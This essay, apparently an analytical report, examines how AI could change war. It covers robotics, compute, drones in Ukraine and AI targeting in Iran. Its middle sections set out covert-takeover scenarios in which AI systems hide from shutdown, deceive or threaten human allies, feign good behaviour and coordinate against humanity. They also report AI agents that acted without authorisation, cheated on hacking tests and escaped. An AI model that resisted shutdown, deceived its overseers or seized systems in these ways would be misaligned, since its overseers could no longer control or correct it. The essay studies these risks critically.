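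AI-controlled robots have begun factory work on a small scale. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93 per cent of attempts, a task its predecessor always failed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52 per cent. Humanoid robots running DeepMind's models also sorted metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long they took or whether they kept up with the line.

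If a product took fifty steps and a robot got each one right 96 per cent of the time, only about one product in eight would have no mistakes. People can correct the mistakes today, and robots may learn to correct their own, but in a factory with no people in it, robots would also have to repair the machines, install new ones and cope with late deliveries.

Robots are also slow and expensive. Playground calculates that, if progress continues at the pace since September, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. At an American labourer's wage of roughly $20 an hour, $12 buys more than half an hour of human work. The forecast also relies on only three months of progress to predict a year.

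Each new language model may now also improve robot control, so the success of general-purpose models is some evidence against a long delay between AI ability and robot ability, at least in software. But it doesn't shorten the time it takes to build robots. In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar estimated that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total.

### Compute and the pace of science

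AI might also change military power through research, long before robots can run factories. The most important resource for this is compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask, but do not answer, whether compute will become a decisive resource for national power, as coal and oil once were.

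The reasoning is that developers with more compute can train more capable models, run more copies of them and let each one work longer on a problem. A country with ten times its rival's compute might therefore make scientific discoveries much faster. Pruet and colleagues also consider military planning. Some moves look good at first and turn out badly only many decisions later, so a side that could plan further ahead could set traps its enemy couldn't foresee. A small increase in compute might then make a sudden difference, if it let a side plan just far enough ahead to see the trap.

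One proposal is for governments to measure how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computing capacity in an emergency. These measures would be the modern equivalents of a country's steel output and the number of days it needed to mobilise.

Pruet and colleagues' main example is submarines. Britain, France, the United States and Russia rely on submarines that carry nuclear missiles because an enemy can't destroy them in a first strike without finding them. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the ten years to 2040 would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what anyone had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. They add that no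 military has the organisation or experience to cope with a century of military science every decade.

The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the example works only if experiments keep up with ideas. Researchers would have to build the new sensors and test them at sea, and manufacturers would have to make enough to cover an ocean. Davidson and Hadshar suggest more generally that some fields may not speed up until an industrial explosion has provided more equipment for experiments.

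Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and found "deep technical uncertainty". None of them was confident of predicting what AI would do. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could write several times as much text in a day as all the books in history. They thought this output had not yet changed what national power rests on, either because the models weren't good enough or because nobody had worked out how to use them on such a scale.

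All four of them work for OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of compute and would benefit if governments came to see compute as a strategic resource. That is a reason to be cautious about how they frame the question, although leaving it unresolved does little to promote OpenAI's interests.

### Electricity as a precedent

Many people compare AI to electricity, and electricity changed armies slowly. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), treat AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into most industries and need changes in other technologies before they are fully useful. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better systems for aiming guns, rather than the rays that people in the 1890s imagined would kill at a distance.

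Even these took decades to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had its first wireless sets by 1900, but the Royal Navy's worldwide radio network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899, but it took another fifteen years to adopt it fully because senior officers thought radio would weaken their authority aboard their own ships.

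Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours countries with a broad industrial base in that technology. The Russian army tried hard to adopt electricity. It paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised companies, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few electricians, and it imported important components. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

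Russia kept much closer to Britain in submarines, which a fairly small group of specialists could master. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general poverty and military conservatism can't explain why Russia fell so far behind in electricity.

If AI follows the same timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. This is the weaker half of Ding and Dafoe's argument, because a capable AI system could do much of the work of introducing AI, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory or train an electrician. Some of the old delays came from people defending their positions, as the American naval officers did, and an AI adversary might face less of this resistance. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that AI's autonomy sets it apart from electricity, that economies may be adopting new technologies faster than they used to,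 and that they have studied only one case. They are right, though, that fast technical progress is different from widespread use. The trial at Mercedes-Benz, for example, is impressive engineering but has not yet changed how the company makes cars.

Their point about industry is more convincing. If they are right, an AI adversary that could use only a few data centres and a drone workshop would be like Russia, which had excellent mines but hardly any telephones.

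### Why war is hard for AI

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and international relations, doubts that AI's success in business will carry over to war. His *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes current AI as a cheap way of making predictions, which are useful only to someone with good data and a clear idea of what to do with the answer. A taxi app can predict journey times because it has records of millions of trips, accurate maps and customers who all want to get somewhere. Laws and shared standards keep the arrangement stable.

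War has few of these advantages. Each war differs from the last, the enemy hides and lies, and commanders on the same side disagree about what they are trying to achieve. An enemy who knows an army relies on AI can feed the AI false data or move the fighting somewhere its training data doesn't cover. Lindsay calls AI "an economic product of peace". He expects it to be most useful in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, where military work is most like civilian work.

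Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, adds that military power "is not a simple production function", so more chips and better algorithms don't necessarily make an army more effective. He also expects AI to make people more important in war, because good human judgement becomes more valuable when predictions are easier to produce.

Part of this argument has aged badly, because in 2023 Lindsay dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction and treated judgement as something only people could supply. An AI adversary would have its own goals and use its own judgement, good or bad, about how to pursue them. The problem of data would remain, because the AI would be fighting a new kind of war against opponents who were trying to deceive it.

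In *Comment on Scharre*, the economist Gross is also cautious about how quickly armies can change. The defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that military advantage in this century will depend on data, compute, talent and institutions. Gross replies that these have to work together as a system, and that such systems are very hard to build. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, an earlier attempt to link vehicles, sensors and weapons, failed because it was too complex.

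A major war can help a country catch up in military technology faster. Germany had the most advanced military technology at the start of the Second World War, and the United States had it by the end. But Gross points out that the Americans already had the scientists and factories they mobilised. An AI adversary that started a war without an industrial base could not count on catching up in the same way.

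Lindsay's argument is mainly about combat, but an industrial explosion would happen in factories, which are orderly places with fixed standards and plenty of measurements. He expects AI to do well in those conditions. Even if he is right that AI will disappoint generals, it could still give one side many times more weapons than the other. War might disrupt the factories too, though, especially if they relied on parts from abroad.

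### How the two views fit together

In most of these accounts, AI changes war by changing the economy, which is consistent with Engels's view of military power. The robots Davidson and Hadshar describe would matter to an army because they would produce more. Ding and Dafoe count higher industrial productivity among electricity's main military effects, since electric factories made mass production possible and American industry went on to build more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War. Pruet and colleagues, who focus mostly on research, also note that broad technological and economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

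The way to measure an economy's military strength would change. In past wars, population and wealth per head both mattered, but population could become a poor guide. If robots did most of the work, a country of five million people with cheap electricity and a good supply of chips might produce more weapons than a country of a hundred million.

The two views could still differ over research. A country or an AI adversary with a lot of compute might discover a decisive weapon that was cheap to build, and become far more dangerous than its factories alone would make it. Nuclear weapons have already had this effect for North Korea to some extent. The submarine example is less clear, because a network of sensors across an ocean would itself be a large industrial project.

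Without such a discovery, an AI adversary's strength in a long war would depend on whether it could keep factories running without human help. In late 2026, robots could sort brackets on a car production line but could not run the plant.

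## The case that the conflict would not look like a war

An AI adversary that could not keep its own factories running would have good reason to avoid a long war with a large industrial state, and might look for another way to get what it wanted. Some writers expect AI systems to gather strength secretly until resistance is hopeless. Others expect an attack on a society's shared sense of what is real, or think people could lose control of their societies without any attack.

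### Covert takeover

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a person. He defined defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly confining everyone. He considered only whether AI systems could do this if they worked together, not why they would want to.

Earlier arguments had mostly relied on an AI system far more intelligent than any human, but Karnofsky's relied on a large number of human-level ones. He supposed that a developer trains the first human-level system in about 2036, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that one copy then needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is about 300 million years, or about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred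 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and work out how to run more copies on each one.

Both inputs are very uncertain. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, the same resources would run three million copies, which is closer in size to a large army than to a large country.

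People could also switch off the computers, so Karnofsky thinks the AI systems would look for somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent buildings and servers for them in return for money or inventions, or because the systems had deceived or threatened them. A government might shelter the systems, or they might stay on a company's machines and appear to be doing their normal work. In the meantime they would mostly behave well, just as people planning a revolution avoid small uprisings that are bound to fail.

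This scenario would still end in violence. Once the AI systems were strong enough, they would use weapons, robots or control of other people's computers to overpower everyone else. The conflict would resemble a coup, in which the conspirators plan in secret for a long time and the fighting is brief.

In online discussions of AI risk, some people argue that a capable AI system would avoid even a short fight, because fighting destroys useful things and gives humans a reason to unite. A rich and powerful system could pay most people to cooperate, and any remaining violence would look like counter-terrorism against the few who refused. Another suggestion is that the takeover would look like the rise of a very successful company. Its AI would be extremely good at acquiring resources, and it would have lobbyists, advertisers and shareholders on its side.

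In all these versions, there is no identifiable enemy with its own territory. On paper, people or companies would own the AI side's land and servers. There would probably be no settlement, because a government can't negotiate with an enemy it doesn't know about. Supply would matter as much as it did to Engels, but the AI systems would draw their supplies from the human economy. The argument assumes that the AI systems would cooperate with each other and could hide their aims while they grew.

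### What AI systems can already break into

To get servers of their own, AI systems might have to break into other people's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do this by having them attack simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through one of these networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended.

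AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes results on the institute's hardest network so far. The network had stronger security than earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. The design had also been through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

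The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from doing this kind of work for the public. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

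Results against real software and hardware were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

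A defended state is a much harder target than one unwatched company. It has thousands of networks running on different equipment, and it keeps some of its most important systems off the internet. Its staff can disconnect machines and restore them from backups. It could lose many of its computers and still have soldiers and police.

The test also measured only whether a model could break in. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario would have to stay hidden for years, and a test on a network with no defenders can't show whether they could. AISI noted that a model in its earlier test networks was not penalized for setting off alerts. The results make it much more believable that an AI system could seize computers, but provide very little evidence about whether it could keep them secretly.

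### Whether AI systems could keep the secret

A conspiracy gets harder to hide as it grows. If each of 300 million copies of an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving itself away, about 300 would do so each year.

Large secrets sometimes last. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain read German codes during the Second World War, and the public didn't learn about it until the 1970s. But the Soviet Union knew during the war, because John Cairncross, who worked there, was passing it documents.

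People have already caught AI systems doing things nobody had authorised. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why a model called Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or suppliers that the target trusts. It also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. Nobody knows how many other cases people have missed, and Anthropic discovered its four break-ins only afterwards.

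Karnofsky expects incidents like these, and thinks people would catch individual systems misbehaving but keep using AI anyway. The events of 2026 fit his prediction quite well, since OpenAI resumed training less than two weeks after the September escape.

So the AI systems might only have to hide that the incidents were part of a common plan, which is easier than hiding every incident, although one copy with good evidence could expose the plan. If it did, nearly everyone would have a reason to take the same side, which is rarely true in a civil war. Governments might still respond too slowly, as they have to other global problems.

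### Whether AI systems would cooperate with each other

The 300 million copies would be a danger on the scale Karnofsky describes only if they acted together. He argues that the AI systems of different companies and countries wouldn't keep each other in check, as some people expect, if they had more in common with each other than with humans and were willing to work together. He thinks this is reasonably likely if developers train them all in very similar ways. Copies of a single model would be even more alike, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do.

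But two copies can have the same goal and still be rivals. If each wants to keep itself running and there is only enough electricity for one, they would compete for it. Copies would find it easier to cooperate if they all wanted the same thing to happen in the world and didn't care which of them survived. They would also need to plan without people noticing, and a copy might do better by informing on the others if humans offered it a large enough reward.

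Zweibelson expects AI systems to fight each other. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for a single authority that runs a whole society, and thinks a superintelligent system in that position would not tolerate a rival. In his 2030 scenario, the American and Chinese systems destroy each other within hours. The systems can't harm people directly, but almost all advanced technology stops working. People end up living as their ancestors did in the seventeenth century, unsure which side won.

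If Zweibelson is right, a state might be able to ally with one AI system against another, though its people could still suffer badly in the fighting.

Others suggest that an AI system might deliberately encourage rivalry between countries. It could leak its own design to several of them, and each government would give its copy more and more control out of fear of the others. Eventually the governments would discover that the copies had been on the same side. This would work only if the copies stayed loyal to each other while rival governments retrained them, watched them and used them to fight.

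### Phantasmal war

In *War Becoming Phantasmal*, Zweibelson (2024) calls a conflict that people can't follow or even detect a "phantasmal war". The idea that humans control wars is itself fairly modern. Zweibelson points out that premodern societies often believed supernatural forces decided how a war went.

A phantasmal war targets a society's shared sense of what is real, rather than its army or its will to resist, and people might lose one without knowing it had happened. Zweibelson imagines an AGI system flooding social media with convincing fake videos while it crashes financial markets and paralyses essential services, and nobody can tell who is responsible. He predicts that "no soldier will leave the barracks", because the social reality that motivates soldiers will have collapsed.

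Zweibelson finds a precedent in the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, who thought that all war was deception and that a great general could win without a battle. Western doctrine, by contrast, is aimed at a decisive result on the battlefield. Zweibelson doubts that a system much cleverer than people would limit itself to the ideas of nineteenth-century European soldiers.

His most detailed example is an imagined attack on Taiwan. Chinese ships launch swarms of drones while the island's infrastructure starts to fail. Almost overnight, 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. The only pattern outsiders can find is that the remaining 20 per cent seem not to use certain social media or have much access to a computer.

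In this scenario, China uses AGI against Taiwan, so a human government is still behind the attack. If an AI adversary did the same thing for its own purposes, the conflict would have hardly any features of a traditional war. The AI could make people give way without violence. They couldn't identify their enemy, and they couldn't surrender because they wouldn't know they were at war. The legal distinction between soldiers and civilians would lose much of its purpose, since the attack would target everyone's minds at once.

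The argument assumes an enormous gap in intelligence. Zweibelson describes a system with the brainpower of ten million Einsteins and Newtons, which is well outside the range in which Goldstein thinks military strategy applies. The argument also assumes that such a system could, within days, change what most people in a country want. Intelligence might not be enough for that, because people often keep their political loyalties despite very good arguments against them.

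The Taiwan example also gives some reason to think people would notice. If only people who stayed off certain social media still wanted to resist, a polling company could find that out quickly, and the government could block those sites and speak to people by radio. The Chinese fleet offshore would also be a traditional sign of war.

Zweibelson also gives the attack two conflicting aims. It is supposed to leave people unable to tell fact from fiction and to persuade them of something in particular, but people who no longer trust anything they see on a screen are harder to persuade that way.

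The claim that humans could not perceive the war is very hard to test, because people would notice nothing unusual either if there were no war or if an AI system were hiding one perfectly. Zweibelson accepts this and goes further, writing that once any society has AGI, nobody could be certain that they were not already in a phantasmal war. That may be true, but it doesn't identify any signs that a defence ministry could look for.

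Parts of the idea can be tested. Researchers can measure how many people change their minds after talking to an AI system, and how long the change lasts. AISI published large experiments on AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025. Armies can run exercises to see whether officers notice faked orders. Zweibelson himself says that today's AI can't produce a phantasmal war, so it is useful to track how quickly these abilities are improving.

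### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any AI system attacking them or planning to take power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The paper suggests it may matter more that economies and governments can't work without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

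In Charles Tilly's account of the modern state, rulers who needed their subjects' money and military service had to give them something in return, and this helped to produce public education and wider political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in the same position.

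Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that even a dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and they can refuse, or stand aside while somebody overthrows him. A government with automated forces wouldn't face this danger, and AI surveillance might let it stop protests before they began.

Competition makes all this hard to prevent. A company that kept people in charge of every decision could lose business to one that didn't, and a country that did so might fall behind its rivals. Some remedies also create new problems. If a government taxed AI companies and gave the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people might be quite rich, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them and might have no influence over it. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until many people couldn't afford to live.

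*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as something that many AI systems bring about together, without a single defining event.

All five features of traditional war are missing here. Nobody is attacking, so there is no enemy to identify, no army to supply, no violence to limit and nobody to surrender to. It would not be a war under Clausewitz's definition or Goldstein's, and the AI systems would not be AI adversaries, because they would not be using force. But it could decide a later war in advance, because a state that had let AI take over its army, factories and tax base would have little left to fight with.

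The argument assumes that competition will keep pushing people out and that people will fail to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the second assumption ignores a lot of history. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers threatened by AI are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička expects societies to split between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost out because of it. He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

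The Luddites resisted new machines but didn't keep them out, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues would expect automated police to make a modern revolt even harder. But people would probably start to resist when AI began to take their jobs, and at that point most soldiers and police officers might still be human. If the resistance turned violent, it could become a civil war between two groups of people, with AI systems working for one or both.

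## What wars fought with AI have shown so far

Armies already use AI in war. Russian and Ukrainian forces use it in some of their drones, and American forces have used it to pick targets in Iran. By late 2026, better AI had not let a side in either war get ahead without more weapons, troops or patience than its enemy. This suggests that AI has not replaced production, numbers and organisation as what decides wars.

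### Drones in Ukraine

The most common drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera, usually straight into the target. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, which roughly fits his figure.

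Most FPV drones fly once, so these totals are more like counts of artillery shells than of aircraft. Long-range drones, which can reach oil refineries deep inside Russia, are much scarcer. In August Ukraine made about 300 a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

By October, the Ukrainian defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). The title overstates the increase, because 3.7 times as many is a rise of 270 per cent and the figure covers only deliveries to one agency. The ministry gave part of the credit to foreign partners. The European Union alone paid Ukraine 1.2 billion euros on 7 October,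 so Ukraine's drone supply partly reflects its allies' wealth, which is consistent with Harrison's account of the world wars.

Russia's output is harder to establish. Vladimir Putin said Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, but that figure is a poor guide to output in 2026.

Drones are very cheap compared with what they destroy. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, quotes a 2024 article by Mark Milley, formerly the most senior American general, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. They wrote that a simple FPV drone can cost $500 and that ten of them can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank, which makes the tank 2,000 times as expensive as the drones. That comparison overstates the drones' advantage, because many drones miss or lose their signal and $10 million is a high price for a refurbished Soviet tank. But even if it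 took a hundred drones to stop a $1 million tank, the tank would still cost twenty times as much as the drones. The pilots, their training and the scout drones that find the tank would add to the cost of the attack.

Cheap drones also threaten other drones. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that buys interceptor drones, says the interceptors cost under $2,000 each and can bring down the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian long-range attack drone. Most estimates of the Geran's price are in the tens of thousands of dollars. Without interceptor drones, Ukraine would sometimes have to use missiles costing millions.

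Milley and Schmidt credited drones with two thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. Military analyst Michael Kofman, quoted in Noahpinion, says drones also cause most of the daily casualties. Roman Kostenko, a member of Ukraine's parliament, put the share at about 70 per cent in early 2025.

Milley and Schmidt use the tank figure as evidence that AI is changing war, but in 2024 people were flying nearly all of these drones. Some now carry software that can follow a target over the last few hundred metres after the pilot selects it, and Ukraine has experimented with swarms that fly themselves. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that a human operator always makes the final decision to strike. The figures from Ukraine are therefore good evidence about cheap machines in huge numbers, but much weaker evidence about AI.

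### Why the front has hardly moved

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. The enemy can jam it by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies, which leaves the pilot without video. Drone makers respond by changing frequencies, and the enemy adjusts its jammers to match. Both armies have therefore started to use drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, but it adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag on trees.

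Software that lets a drone finish its attack without a signal from its pilot is another answer to jamming. It would also let pilots, who are now prime targets, work further from the front. Kofman reports that Rubicon, a Russian drone formation, hunts Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles and trains other Russian units to do the same. Both sides have also set up dense radar networks to find incoming drones.

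The strategist Colin Gray predicted this kind of cycle in 1996, when many American officers thought that satellites and precision weapons had transformed war. Wirtz applies Gray's argument to drones. Gray wrote that in war "what worked yesterday might not work tomorrow, precisely because it worked yesterday". Enemies study a successful weapon for weaknesses. They also copy it, which is especially easy when the parts come from civilian industry, as most drone parts do. An army that relies on a flow of information also becomes vulnerable to losing it.

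Because both sides have drones, neither can easily attack. Kofman describes a "kill zone" reaching 20 to 25 kilometres from the forward troops, in which drones and artillery can hit almost anything that moves. RBC-Ukraine reports that drones became so numerous that Russia stopped sending assault groups of 30 to 50 soldiers. Smaller groups have a better chance of getting through, but a handful of soldiers can't take much ground or hold it against a counterattack. Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

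Troops still survive by staying dispersed and hidden, which is Biddle's point about force employment. The Prussian Guard learned to spread out at St. Privat for much the same reason. Older weapons are still useful. When fog, wind or rain grounds many drones, armies rely more on artillery. Even in good weather, drones work better after a barrage has disrupted the enemy's jammers and air defences.

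The stalemate may not be typical of future wars. Wirtz thinks an army with good reconnaissance, drone-killing weapons and well-coordinated tanks, artillery and aircraft might break through before the defender's drones could do much. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has managed this. Their war shows what happens when two sides with similar drones adapt to each other. A war in which only one side had very capable AI could be quite different.

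### Faster targeting in Iran

The war on Iran was much less equal. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests targets and helps officers match weapons to them. Officers can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking and dragging on a screen, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

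*AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published by The Washington Institute and written by Patricia Brennan, an American air force officer, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. According to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, whom Brennan cites, AI cut the time it took for intelligence about threats to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

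It is hard to tell how many of the 1,000 strikes the Americans could have made without AI. Albergotti's sources say that fixed sites such as military bases come from a list that thousands of people have built over decades. AI mostly helps to find targets that are moving or previously unknown. After the first day, the average fell to about 320 targets a day. A drop like that would be expected in a campaign that began with a long prepared list, but shortages of aircraft or bombs could also have caused it. The software could speed up planning, but the United States still needed a very large air force and a stock of weapons to carry out the plans.

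### The strike on Minab

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the compound, but Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

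In March, The New York Times reported that an American military inquiry had provisionally found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and press reports differ on how much AI contributed.

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed it on human error. His sources said analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. He thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

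Later reports attribute a larger role to the software. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, old imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that Maven may simply have carried over the site's old classification as military, and that Claude apparently had no decisive role.

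Three people told CNN that the targeting platform had displayed warnings to recheck the old intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The head of its British business told MyJoyOnline that it is up to militaries to decide how they use AI targeting.

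These accounts are largely compatible. Analysts could have failed to update the record years earlier, Maven could have repeated the error in its recommendation, and officers working through hundreds of targets could have approved it without checking again. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision, which is consistent with this sequence. It is still disputed whether the officers would have checked more carefully if they had worked more slowly or trusted the software less.

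Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what the military already does. Militaries could also use AI to challenge those assumptions. After Minab, the American command responsible for the region tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American military AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

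### What the strikes achieved

The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The Brookings commentary had warned that AI might encourage a government to try this kind of opening strike. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the war continued.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said his forces met their military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours and American interests. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. Both could be right, because destroying launchers and bases is a smaller aim than making a government give in.

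By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had "mostly exhausted" the list of targets. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which remained effectively blockaded.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Targeting software finds targets but doesn't determine whether hitting them will change the enemy's mind, and in Iran the strikes evidently didn't. American commanders had also run short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan without winning, so with AI they seem to have run into the same problem sooner.

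Iran is also a difficult case for the economic view. The United States and Israel were far richer and had better weapons and AI, but after nine months they had not won, much as the United States failed to win in Vietnam.

### Industrial attrition or armies with few people

These wars can be read as wars of industrial attrition in which AI is one more input, like radio or the helicopter. Two American air force majors, Adam Satterfield and Christopher Grimm, argued this in The Hill's *No, AI will not win the next war*, before the recent surge in drone production. They pointed out that Germany's V-1 and V-2 missiles were a great technical advance but killed fewer people in Britain than ordinary bombing had. Helicopters evacuated about 900,000 troops in Vietnam and saved many lives, but didn't change the outcome. The majors expected large wars to keep depending on industry, supply and the willingness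 to bear losses.

On this reading, each new use of AI will help until the enemy copies or counters it. Fronts will still move slowly, and the side that can produce more and hold out longer will win.

Alternatively, the war in Ukraine may be an early sign that armies will need very few people, as Noahpinion predicts. Some evidence supports this. Kofman found very little infantry near the front, and most Ukrainian units had at least a platoon of ground robots.

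So far, though, people are still involved in the fighting, but from further behind the front. As infantry losses fell in many Ukrainian brigades, drone crews and supply troops took a larger share of the casualties. The ground robots also need operators with more skill and training.

Both readings predict that drone production will keep rising, so the production totals can't show which is right. Other figures could.

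| Figure | If AI is one more input to attrition | If armies are coming to need few people |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that one operator can direct at once | Stays low, because jamming and deception keep people busy | Rises to dozens, then hundreds |
| Share of strikes that nobody steers after launch | Grows, then stalls as the enemy adapts | Grows until it covers nearly all strikes |
| People needed to hold and supply a kilometre of front | Falls a little, then levels off | Keeps falling |
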